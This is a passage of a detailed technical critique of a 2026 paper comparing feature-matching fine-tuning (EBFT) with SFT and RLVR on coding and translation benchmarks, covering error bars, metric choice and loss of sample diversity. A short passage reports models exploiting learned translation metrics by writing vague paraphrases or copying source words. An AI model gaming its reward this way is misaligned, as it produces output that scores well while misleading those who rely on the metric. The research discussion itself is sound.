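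The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. With 164 problems and a success rate near 50%, a HumanEval score has a standard error of about 4 points from the limited number of problems alone. For MBPP it is about 3 points.

Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than this if they mostly solve and miss the same ones, because only problems that exactly one model solves affect the difference in their scores. The paper does not report how many such problems there are. If they make up a quarter of each benchmark, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference is about 6 problems on HumanEval and 8 on MBPP. The table converts EBFT's leads under greedy decoding into numbers of problems.

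| EBFT's lead over | HumanEval, 164 problems | MBPP, 257 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 24 | 13 |
| SFT | 6 | 19 |
| RLVR | 7 | 7 |

On HumanEval alone, feature matching's leads over SFT and RLVR could easily be due to chance. Its lead over SFT on MBPP is more than twice the standard error.

MultiPL-E contributes about 1,300 more results, but they come from the same underlying problems as HumanEval, so they add less information than 1,300 independent results would. On the same assumption about disagreement, the difference between two models' averages over all three benchmarks has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. EBFT's 6.5-point lead over SFT with greedy decoding is two to three standard errors, and its 1.3-point lead over RLVR is less than one. The comparison with RLVR is compatible with anything from a 5-point deficit to a 7-point lead, so "matches RLVR" means that this experiment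 was too small to separate the two methods. Differences between training runs would widen that range.

The number of settings tried also favours EBFT. Jelassi and colleagues describe nine combinations of settings for EBFT on each task, four for SFT and two for RLVR. If all settings for a method were equally good and chance made their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of nine runs would on average score 2.2 points above a typical run, the best of four 1.5 points and the best of two 0.8 points. Picking the best run would then give EBFT an advantage of about 1.4 points over RLVR, as large as its lead under greedy decoding, but only 0.7 points over SFT.

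That calculation applies only if the researchers chose runs by their benchmark scores. They label the main results "best results per method" but don't say how they chose the best. By contrast, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* selects every checkpoint by its success rate on held-out problems, so lucky test scores can't affect the choice.

The tables contain a hint that the benchmarks did play a part. For RLVR, the three greedy scores average to the published figure of 53.5%. For SFT they average to 49.9%, although the published average is 48.3%, and for EBFT they average to 55.6% instead of 54.8%. The same happens on pass@1, pass@4 and pass@16, and where the two averages differ, the one calculated from the separate scores is always higher. This would be expected if the detailed table takes the best score on each benchmark from different runs, while the published average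 comes from a single run. Other explanations are possible. The effect on the main comparison is modest, since averaging the separate scores reduces EBFT's lead over SFT from 6.5 to 5.7 points.

Varying the weight of the cross-entropy term from 0 to 0.1 barely affected HumanEval accuracy, so EBFT's gains over the base model do not depend on a lucky choice of that weight. Removing both the diversity term and the cross-entropy term did lower accuracy.

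EBFT's advantage over SFT appears on both training sets, which is the best evidence that it is real. EBFT scores higher than SFT on every benchmark and measure, in all 12 comparisons on OpenCodeInstruct and all 8 on SwallowCode. These comparisons overlap heavily because they reuse the same problems and models, but the two training sets required separate runs, so the same group has already repeated the result once on different data.

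### Replications and later versions

The preprint is dated 17 March 2026. Jelassi and colleagues later presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and made the same accuracy claims in their abstract.

The researchers released their code, and winglian merged a separate implementation into Axolotl on 24 March, so other people can run the method. The Axolotl implementation includes example configurations for Llama and Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters. The quick-start example in the guide *EBFT Training* runs for 20 training steps on 500 examples, which is enough to check that the software works, but the guide includes no benchmark scores. Lara and Domingo-Enrich briefly mention Microsoft's internal use of EBFT at the end of their talk but give no results from it.

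No independent replication of the coding results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A useful replication would train each method with several random seeds, use held-out problems to choose the settings, and include SFT at lower learning rates and RLVR with partial credit.

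## Accuracy on translation benchmarks

A sentence can have many acceptable translations, and no program can decide whether a given one is right, so RLVR has no true verifier for translation. Feature matching was designed for this kind of task.

Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, on 100,000 sentence pairs from ALMA, a collection of human translations. They tested the trained models on three benchmarks:

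- WMT'22 contains news and general text, close in style to the training data.
- MTNT contains Reddit comments with typos, slang and switches between languages.
- OpenSubtitles contains short, informal lines from films and television.

RLVR training used the word-overlap score BLEU as the reward, but the main test measure was the learned metric COMET. COMET has consistently agreed with human judgement better than BLEU, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

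### Where the COMET gains come from

The table gives COMET scores for greedy decoding.

| Model | WMT'22 | MTNT | OpenSubtitles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.658 | 0.644 |
| One epoch of SFT (the warm start) | 0.733 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.711 |
| SFT | 0.747 | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.717 |
| EBFT | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| EBFT after warm start | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.734 |
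| RLVR | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.684 | 0.697 |
| RLVR after warm start | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.724 |

Without a warm start, EBFT's average lead over SFT is 0.008. All of that lead comes from MTNT, and SFT is slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks. The blog post's claim that EBFT has the best COMET score on WMT'22 is true only of the warm-started version. That version beats SFT on all three benchmarks, but by less than 0.01 outside MTNT.

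Readers may not notice differences of that size. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports a small preference study in four languages, in which people could perceive large gains in automatic scores but not small ones.

EBFT does a little better relative to SFT when the models sample at a temperature of 0.6 than when they use greedy decoding, because sampling lowers SFT's quality more. A single sample from EBFT scores 0.713 on average, against 0.696 for SFT, and EBFT scores higher on every benchmark.

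Noisy spelling may be only part of the reason for the large lead on MTNT. The published MTNT examples are translations from English into French, while ALMA's human translations pair English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. French was therefore probably a new target language for the fine-tuned models. If so, MTNT tests transfer to another language as well as to Reddit's style.

One epoch of RLVR also raises the MTNT score, from 0.705 at the warm start to 0.727. One epoch of EBFT raises it to 0.742, while the full SFT run ends at 0.703. RLVR with a BLEU reward thus achieves more than half of EBFT's gain. Training on the model's own samples seems to help here even when the reward is crude.

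The warm start matters more for RLVR in translation than in coding. It raises RLVR's average by 0.027 and EBFT's by 0.009, which supports the researchers' claim that a weak starting model hurts EBFT less than RLVR. BLEU may be part of the reason, because it barely distinguishes one poor translation from another. A translation that shares no four-word sequence with its reference scores zero or close to it, depending on the formula's smoothing.

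### RLVR's results on its own reward

BLEU gives a different ranking from COMET. These are again scores for greedy decoding.

| Model | WMT'22 | MTNT | OpenSubtitles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| SFT | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| EBFT | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.136 | 0.182 |
| EBFT after warm start | 0.217 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.185 |
| RLVR | 0.192 | 0.202 | 0.135 | 0.176 |
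| RLVR after warm start | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.152 | 0.195 |

Warm-started RLVR has the highest average, as expected for a model trained on BLEU. Compared with the warm-start checkpoint, it gains 0.037 in BLEU and 0.013 in COMET, while warm-started EBFT gains 0.027 in BLEU and 0.023 in COMET. Using COMET as the main measure therefore favours EBFT, although COMET is also the better measure of translation quality.

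Without a warm start, RLVR fails to beat EBFT on BLEU, even though RLVR trains directly on BLEU and EBFT never uses it in training. EBFT leads by 0.006 with greedy decoding, and the two tie on single samples. A model trained on a metric should at least win on that metric, so this RLVR run probably fell well short of what the method can achieve. Its COMET deficit of 0.028 is therefore weak evidence about RLVR in general. The warm-started comparison, where EBFT leads by 0.010, is fairer.

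### What a different reward would change

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards by training the same models with each. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. The rewards were BLEU, COMETKiwi, and the sum of the two. COMETKiwi is a relative of COMET that rates a translation using the source sentence but no reference translation. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on a 100-point scale. XCOMET is another learned metric, which was not used in any of the rewards.

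| Reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | English to Chinese: XCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | Chinese to English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.9 | 67.1 | 14.3 | 76.8 |
| BLEU | 33.7 | 65.7 | 21.5 | 81.7 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.3 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 86.0 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 36.3 | 72.1 | 22.5 | 84.1 |

For translation into Chinese, training with BLEU as the reward more than doubled the BLEU score but left the XCOMET score slightly below the untrained model's. Adding COMETKiwi to the reward raised XCOMET by 6.4 points in that direction and by 2.4 in the other. The combined reward also produced higher BLEU scores than the BLEU reward alone, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter model in both directions.

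On this 100-point scale, EBFT scores 2.8 COMET points higher than RLVR, or 1.0 point higher when both have a warm start. The two sets of gains can't be directly subtracted because the metrics and models differ, but changing RLVR's reward could plausibly remove or reverse EBFT's lead.

Feng and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with COMETKiwi, without any explicit reasoning step, beat SFT by about 1.5 XCOMET points on the two training directions. Its lead was 3.4 points on English to Japanese, which neither model had trained on, so feature matching is evidently not the only method that transfers better than SFT.

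Learned metrics also have a weakness, because a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. When *Translation with Thought* (2026) rewarded only a COMET-type score, BLEU fell quickly because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. The paper then switched to a combination of BLEU and COMET. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents similar failures with MetricX, another learned metric.

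Rewards based on overlap can also work well. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) used chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of whole words and so gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. According to *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning with a chrF reward has consistently beaten SFT on legal translation. Legal texts reuse fixed terms, so similarity to a reference is a reasonable guide to quality. It is a worse guide for social media, where *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that metrics of surface similarity systematically favour the worst translations. This is a reason to distrust the BLEU scores on MTNT, including the ones that favour RLVR.

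### A stronger RLVR baseline

Developers of translation models now commonly combine several rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that starts from an SFT checkpoint and uses MetricX together with two models that mark errors and unnatural phrasing in particular spans of the translation, so the model being trained gets feedback on individual phrases. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines XCOMET with scores from a large language model, a reward for correct terminology and a penalty for repetition, added because models tended to repeat themselves late in training.

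Learned rewards also work for models about the size of the EBFT model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained translation models of 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters using only source sentences. Half the reward came from COMETKiwi, and the other half was the cosine similarity between the LaBSE vectors of the source and the translation. LaBSE is a frozen network that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, even in different languages. The LaBSE half of the reward resembles EBFT's alignment term, but it compares the sample with the source instead of a reference and has no diversity term to balance it.

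Reinforcement learning improved both models on all 13 languages tested. With about 1,000 training sentences per language, it raised a character-overlap score about as much as one epoch of SFT on the same sentences with translations. Three epochs of SFT did better on average, usually by a small margin. Arabic was the clearest exception, with a gain of 1.27 points for SFT and 0.10 for reinforcement learning.

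A stronger baseline to compare with EBFT would start from SFT and use a reward that combines BLEU or chrF with a learned metric and penalizes badly formatted output. The comparison would need human raters or a metric not used in the reward, since a model trained to maximize COMET may score well on it by exploiting its errors.

Such a baseline would use more human supervision than EBFT does, because COMET was trained on many human ratings of translations. Those ratings are scarce for many languages. In Yoruba, for example, COMETKiwi ranked translations of known quality less reliably than LaBSE did, and the larger model in the study by Garcia-Estrada and colleagues got worse on an independent COMET score. EBFT could still help in such cases even if a learned reward beat it on German or Chinese, as long as the frozen model has useful features for the language.

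### Better translation or cleaner stopping?

Jelassi and colleagues publish three MTNT examples, chosen to show typical failures. In one, the source sentence is "Then there are no more available rooms." The base model writes "Il n'y a plus d'espaces disponibles" ("There are no more available spaces"), then adds a line labelled Spanish, another labelled Italian, and further text. The EBFT model writes the same French sentence with "Puis" ("then") in front, and stops.

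Apart from that one word, the untrained model had already produced EBFT's translation. Both versions say "spaces" where the source has "rooms".

RLVR gets the word for rooms right but writes "il y a plus de chambres", followed by lines in Portuguese. The researchers count this as a dropped negation that turns "no more rooms" into "more rooms". Casual French often omits the "n'", so the phrase could mean either, but the Portuguese clearly means that there are more rooms. RLVR therefore made a translation error as well as failing to stop.

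In another example, about tigers taking revenge, RLVR's French is at least as idiomatic as EBFT's until its output switches to Portuguese. The SFT model leaves that sentence in English.

Extra text has a large effect on BLEU. Suppose a model reproduces a ten-word reference exactly and then adds 30 words in other languages. Its BLEU score falls from 1 to about 0.22. A few such outputs can also distort the score for a whole test set, because BLEU is usually computed from word counts pooled over all sentences. If one output in 20 runs to 200 words while the rest have ten, the total length nearly doubles and the score is roughly halved. The greedy BLEU scores were probably pooled in this way. (On OpenSubtitles every model scores higher with sampling than with greedy decoding, although COMET shows the reverse, which suggests that the two BLEU columns use different formulas.)

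It is odd, then, that training with a BLEU reward did not stop the RLVR model from producing extra lines. The model may have stopped doing so in the training languages but not in French. Or the training code may have removed the extra lines before computing the reward, while the evaluation code kept them. The paper does not give enough detail to tell.

Much of the improvement over the base model probably comes from learning to output only the translation. One epoch of SFT accounts for 0.067 of the 0.090 COMET points that warm-started EBFT gains over the base model. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on 20,000 randomly chosen examples raised its COMET score from 73.6 to 82.5 and cut the share of outputs counted as hallucinations from 19% to 4%. If each output that was no longer a hallucination gained 30 points, this would explain about half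 of the 8.9-point improvement.

The same reasoning applies to EBFT's lead over SFT on MTNT. Suppose that an output in the wrong language, or one with a list attached, scores 0.3 lower than a proper translation. Then 11 fewer such failures per 100 outputs would account for EBFT's entire lead of 0.034. That is a large difference between two fine-tuned models, but not implausible if French was new to both. On WMT'22, where the text resembles the training data and such failures should be rarer, EBFT without a warm start does not outscore SFT.

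EBFT may still translate slang and misspelled words better. One could test this without further training by cutting every saved output at the first line break, setting aside those in the wrong language, and comparing COMET scores on the sentences that all the models translated.

Developers can also train for clean output directly. Feng and colleagues had their models put the translation between fixed tags, gave any badly formatted answer a reward of −3, and gave all others at least 1. *R1-T1* (2025) warns that a model may learn to break the format if a poor translation earns less than a badly formatted answer. Training a BLEU-rewarded model with such a rule would show how much of EBFT's advantage over RLVR is due to formatting.

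## Sample diversity and fit to the reference text

Accuracy scores do not measure whether a model can still answer a question in several ways or only repeats one. This matters to anyone who draws many samples and picks the best. It also matters to the case for feature matching, because EBFT's reward, unlike RLVR's, includes a term that penalises samples for resembling one another.

### Why maximising reward narrows output

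RLVR's gradient steps favour a narrow model over a varied one, although its reward does not. The earlier model writes correct programs of types A, B and C with probabilities 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and broken code with probability 0.10, so its average reward is 0.9. The expected gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's probability × (its reward − 0.9), which is 0.054 for A, 0.027 for B, 0.009 for C and −0.09 for the broken code.

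A and B are equally correct, but the model samples A twice as often, so A's logit rises twice as fast. If training continues in small steps until only 1% of the programs are broken, the probabilities of A, B and C reach about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.05. Feature matching would have started to lower A's probability once it passed 0.6, A's share of the references.

Random variation between samples is a second cause of lower entropy. Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 0.5, and chance moves 0.1 of probability from one to the other. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673, whichever answer gains. If a second shift of the same size is equally likely to go either way, entropy will either return to 0.693 or fall to 0.611. The average is 0.652, which is below 0.673. Shifts with no preferred direction therefore reduce entropy on average.

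In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for language models, under a condition on how entropy curves along each update. They also trained a model on its own samples with the same reward for every sample, so that there was nothing to learn. Entropy still fell in the long run, even when every reward was −1, which penalises common answers most often.

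To explain why RLVR does not recover from such shifts, they describe the distribution each method pulls the model towards. The last row of the table extends their scheme to feature matching, which they do not discuss.

| Method | Target | Does the target move during training? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The reference completions | No |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's distribution | No |
| RLVR | The model's own correct answers | Yes |
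| Feature matching | The mean features of the references | No |

An ideal RLVR update would multiply the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, keeping their proportions the same. Real updates are noisy, and any shift in the proportions becomes part of the target for the next update. With a fixed target, later updates can correct the shift.

A third account, given in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model usually cannot reproduce its starting distribution with only the wrong answers removed. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, so training tends towards that when there is little or no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

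### What studies of RLVR have measured

The usual evidence that RL reduces sample diversity is that RL-trained models beat their base models on pass@k at small k but fall behind at large k. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and its scores with 4 to 16 samples by about 4.8 points, but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. According to *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k on maths and coding.

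Longer training makes the decline worse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two hard maths benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so more training on it can hardly raise that score but can make the model's answers less diverse.

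Chen and colleagues argue that the decline doesn't prove RLVR teaches nothing new. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Pass@k counts solved problems, not kinds of solution. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the second directly. They built ModeBench, a set of tasks with many right answers and a checker that identifies which one the model gave. If q_c is the share of correct answers that are of kind c, their diversity score is

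1 − Σ q_c²,

which is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are of different kinds. For the earlier model with the same mix as the references, the score is 0.54. For the model that nearly always writes answer A, it is 0.04, although both are always correct. The model with the right mix and some broken code also scores 0.54, because errors do not count.

This score is closely related to EBFT's plain diversity term. With one-hot features, the average dot product of two samples is the probability that they match, so the term penalises exactly the repetition that the score detects. (With whitening, the penalty applies only to exact duplicates.)

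RLVR lowered the diversity of Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of task and three training objectives. Before RLVR, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way, and one form of RLVR cut that to 22. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports lower diversity after GRPO on all six of its maths benchmarks. One of its diversity scores fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on the olympiad problems.

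A model can be highly accurate and still give almost the same answer every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems from ModeBench eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight attempts at a problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average.

SFT can also reduce a model's output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks diversity in two model lines through SFT, preference training and RLVR. In the line trained to reason at length, the model kept only 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K after SFT alone. In the other line, most of the loss came during preference training, and RLVR then reduced diversity further. The breadth of the SFT data seems to matter, so training on reference text does not preserve diversity unless the references are varied.

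### From one sample to sixteen

Jelassi and colleagues don't report a direct measure of variety, such as the number of different correct programs per problem. The closest substitute is how much scores improve when more samples are drawn. The table shows pass@k averaged over the three coding benchmarks and best-of-k COMET averaged over the three translation benchmarks.

| Model | Coding, k = 1 | Coding, k = 16 | Gain | COMET, k = 1 | COMET, k = 16 | Gain |
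|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.424 | 0.715 | 0.291 | 0.611 | 0.745 | 0.134 |
| One epoch of SFT | 0.440 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 0.691 | 0.793 | 0.102 |
| SFT | 0.455 | 0.728 | 0.273 | 0.696 | 0.795 | 0.099 |
| EBFT | 0.510 | 0.771 | 0.261 | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.082 |
| EBFT after warm start | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.248 | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.076 |
| RLVR | 0.510 | 0.752 | 0.242 | 0.691 | 0.761 | 0.070 |
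| RLVR after warm start | 0.529 | 0.749 | 0.220 | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.063 |

On both tasks, the base model gains most from extra samples, followed by SFT, EBFT and RLVR. On raw code, SFT gains 0.280 and EBFT 0.245.

These gains depend on accuracy as well as variety. A model that is already right most of the time has less to gain from a second attempt. Unreliable formatting also inflates the gain. A model that always writes the same correct program but spoils half its samples with stray text would have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%. The base model has formatting problems of this kind, so its large gain is weak evidence that its programs vary.

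Entropy has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into the entropy of its correct answers, the entropy of its wrong answers and a small term for whether the answer is correct. Wrong answers are usually more varied, so greater accuracy can lower the total even when the correct answers stay as varied as before. If wrong answers have an entropy of 6 and correct answers have an entropy of 2, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the total from 5.4 to 3.8.

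Coding allows a cleaner comparison of EBFT and RLVR, because without a warm start they have the same pass@1. EBFT's pass@16 is 1.9 points higher. But the two gain almost equally on MBPP (0.210 for EBFT and 0.211 for RLVR) and equally on MultiPL-E (0.265). The whole difference comes from HumanEval, where EBFT gains 0.302 and RLVR gains 0.252. This gap is about eight of the 164 problems, on the benchmark where formatting errors seem most common.

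The evidence is broader for the warm-started models, where EBFT gains more than RLVR on all three benchmarks, by 0.028 to 0.047. RLVR starts ahead on average but is slightly behind at 16 samples.

The clearest sign of narrowing under RLVR appears in translation, when each model is compared with the checkpoint it started from. The table shows the change in score from one further epoch of training after the warm start.

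| Change from the warm-start checkpoint | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, COMET | +0.027 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| EBFT, COMET | +0.033 | +0.013 | +0.007 |
| RLVR, BLEU | +0.041 | +0.012 | −0.010 |
| EBFT, BLEU | +0.028 | +0.014 | +0.007 |

RLVR improves a single translation but lowers the score of the best of 16, even on BLEU, the metric it trains on. Greater accuracy cannot explain this drop. In Jelassi and colleagues' runs without a warm start, RLVR's best-of-16 BLEU declined during the second half of training, while EBFT runs with a cross-entropy term held steady or improved.

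EBFT's COMET lead over SFT is 0.017 for one translation and zero for the best of 16. EBFT makes good translations more likely than SFT does, but doesn't improve the best translation the model can produce in 16 attempts.

One limitation of the coding evaluation is that it stops at 16 samples, where RLVR still beats the base model by 3.7 points. The model in *What Broke & Why* also looked better at 16 samples, but worse at 64.

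The low sampling temperature of 0.6 also narrows a model's output, so RLVR, which trains at 1.0, might recover some variety at a higher setting. Testing each model at several temperatures would show how much it recovers. The ModeBench score would be harder to apply to HumanEval because it would require defining when two working programs count as different, but even a rough grouping of the existing samples would be more informative than pass@16.

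### Turning down the diversity term

Jelassi and colleagues also varied α, the weight on the reward's diversity term. The reward is the one derived from the feature-matching loss when α = 1, and only similarity to the reference when α = 0.

Lowering α is equivalent to replacing the target μ with μ/α. In the one-token example, α = 0.5 doubles the target to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. No model can match probabilities that add up to 2, so the optimum moves to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. At α = 0, only the direction of the target matters, and the best response is always A. The researchers call this behaviour mode-seeking and suggest it for uses where closeness to the reference matters more than variety.

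The sweep combined α of 0, 0.5 and 1 with cross-entropy weights γ of 0, 0.03 and 0.1, giving nine runs for each task. All EBFT runs used whitening, so α changed only the penalty for exact duplicates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the smoother diversity term in the theory.

With γ = 0, cross-entropy on held-out text rose during training when α was 0 or 0.5, and fell when α was 1. The one-token example predicts this, because a model that gives some reference tokens almost no probability has a very high cross-entropy. With γ = 0.1, cross-entropy fell about equally fast at all three values of α. A small amount of ordinary SFT loss was evidently enough to prevent the rise.

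The effect on the feature-matching loss is less clear. According to the appendix text, this loss fell faster with α below 1, possibly because the gradient was less noisy. That is plausible, because the diversity term compares only four samples. However, the caption to the coding plots says the loss rose when α and γ were both 0.

Some captions also mix up the two weights. One describes α as the cross-entropy weight and states that it lowers both losses. Another presents the failure at α = 0 as proof that the cross-entropy term matters, although α controls the diversity term. The surrounding text supports a simpler reading, in which γ lowers cross-entropy and a low α is risky when γ is 0.

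Removing both terms hurt accuracy on both coding and translation, while the other settings had little effect. α is meant to trade variety for closeness to the reference, but the plots from the sweep show only accuracy and losses, not the number of distinct outputs. The main results table doesn't give the α used for each best EBFT score, so some of those scores could come from runs with α below 1, whose objective is not a proper scoring rule even without whitening.

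### Fit to held-out text

EBFT's most surprising result is that it predicts held-out reference text better than SFT, even though SFT is trained for that task. The table gives cross-entropy (CE) and conditional feature-matching loss (FM) on 1,000 held-out examples from each dataset. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Coding CE | Coding FM | Raw code CE | Raw code FM | Translation CE | Translation FM |
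|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.631 | 0.369 | 1.870 | 0.637 |
| One epoch of SFT | 0.301 | 0.344 | 0.499 | 0.317 | 2.647 | 0.695 |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.501 | 0.321 | 1.782 | 0.690 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.499 | 0.320 | 1.670 | 0.578 |
| EBFT after warm start | 0.190 | 0.255 | 0.481 | 0.312 | 1.671 | 0.580 |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | – | – | 2.454 | 0.641 |
| RLVR after warm start | 0.389 | 0.402 | – | – | 2.311 | 0.718 |

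On coding, the geometric mean probability of a reference token is 71% under the base model, 75% after SFT, 81% after EBFT and 46% after RLVR. On raw code, EBFT and SFT tie on both losses, although the warm-started version of EBFT does slightly better.

A second table in the paper gives different cross-entropies for the same models. On coding, it reports 0.524 for the base model, 0.408 for SFT, 0.326 for EBFT and 0.806 for RLVR. The column label, "CE Q&A", suggests that these figures include the prompts, which are harder to predict than the answers. EBFT's cross-entropy on coding is 0.082 lower than SFT's in both tables, so EBFT does better than SFT on this measure whichever table is right.

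For translation, the first table shows cross-entropy rising from 1.870 to 2.647 after one epoch of SFT, then falling to 1.782 after a second. The second table gives 2.648 for the one-epoch model, while every other translation entry differs widely between the tables. The 2.647 probably belongs to the second table's measure, in which case the rise is not real.

RLVR does not always have the worst feature-matching loss. On translation, SFT makes the loss clearly worse than the base model's, RLVR barely changes it, and only EBFT improves it.

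On coding, RLVR does make the loss much worse, and lost variety could be the reason. Suppose a model always gives the same completion for each context, drawn at random from the reference distribution. Its conditional loss averages 2V, where V is the loss of a perfect model. The lowest coding loss in the table is 0.255, so V is probably no higher than that, and 2V could be as high as 0.51. RLVR's 0.442 is within that range. But a change of coding style could raise the loss just as much, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the loss alone.

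### Why EBFT's cross-entropy is lower than SFT's

SFT and EBFT train the same network, so SFT could in principle reach any weights that EBFT reaches. EBFT's lower cross-entropy therefore shows that these SFT runs did not reach the best available weights, but it does not show that minimising cross-entropy is a poor way to lower it.

Jelassi and colleagues offer the chi-squared link as an explanation. Even if the four-sample reward followed the whitened loss exactly, the link would explain why EBFT lowers cross-entropy, but not why it lowers it more than direct minimisation does.

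EBFT's lead over SFT comes partly from cross-entropy training, which the best EBFT runs include. On coding, EBFT reaches about 0.21 with γ = 0.1 and about 0.25 with γ = 0, both below SFT's 0.289. The cross-entropy term thus accounts for roughly half of EBFT's lead. The other half needs a different explanation, since the γ = 0 runs never trained on cross-entropy.

Too little training does not seem to be SFT's main problem. A second epoch of SFT lowers coding cross-entropy by only 0.012, from 0.301 to 0.289, while one epoch of EBFT starting from a one-epoch SFT checkpoint lowers it by 0.111.

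But an epoch of EBFT takes far more computing than an epoch of SFT, and it also updates the weights more often. With 16 texts per batch, 100,000 examples give 6,250 updates. SFT used batches of 64 or 128, which give about 1,560 or 780 updates. SFT's learning rates were five to ten times higher, so it could move the weights at least as far, but in fewer and larger steps. Higher rates can leave a model hovering around a good solution without settling into it. An SFT run with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would test this, and would take about half a GPU-hour per epoch.

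The choice of training text may matter too. The main SFT runs train only on the answers. EBFT can sample from any point in a text, so it may also learn from the task descriptions, though it is unclear from the paper whether it does. The tie on raw code fits this explanation, because raw code has no separate prompts and SFT trains on every token. The side experiment with SFT on whole texts counts against it, since cross-entropy on the answers rose. However, that run may have used too high a learning rate, since its accuracy also declined quickly.

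Noise in the SFT gradient is another possibility. Huang and colleagues prove that when a student model already matches its teacher, SFT on sampled answers still produces random updates, while on-policy distillation produces none. In their experiments with teachers close to the student, distillation beat SFT by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average across three maths benchmarks. But with a teacher far from the student, one student scored 47.5 after SFT and 3.2 after distillation.

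EBFT also trains on the model's own samples, but it lacks this advantage. It compares those samples with a single reference, which varies even when the model is perfect, so its updates remain noisy too.

No single explanation covers all three datasets. The tie on raw code makes a general advantage for feature matching unlikely, and the simplest explanation is that SFT was poorly tuned for the coding data with prompts. It is still notable that EBFT lowered cross-entropy without training on it, because a reward based on similarity could easily have raised it.

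### RLVR without a safeguard

RLVR's cross-entropy of 0.774 is less surprising, because its reward does not use the reference solutions and the runs had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Jelassi and colleagues describe the rise as severe damage to the model's quality as a language model, but the number alone does not establish that. The earlier model that nearly always writes answer A has a high cross-entropy, yet all its programs work. A model that drops comments or prefers different variable names would also predict the references badly.

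A warm start cuts RLVR's coding cross-entropy to 0.389, which is still higher than the base model's 0.338. A KL penalty would probably reduce it further, though probably with some loss of accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved diversity but lowered training accuracy. It also argues that the penalty helps most when the base model is already capable.

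Python may be a favourable case. D'Aliberti and colleagues compared a KL penalty with their own remedy on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The penalty reduced accuracy on average but did better on Python, where the starting model's outputs were already varied.

The proposed remedy stores one correct example of each type of solution that the model finds for a training problem, then trains on the stored examples equally, so a type found once counts as much as one found a hundred times. On the same small model, the main version of this method raised pass@8 by 90% relative to ordinary RLVR and nearly doubled the effective number of solution types. The method can preserve only types that the model has found, and it needs a checker that can distinguish them.

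Huang and colleagues instead apply the KL penalty only to the proportions among correct answers, so it doesn't penalize the model for giving fewer wrong ones. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety.

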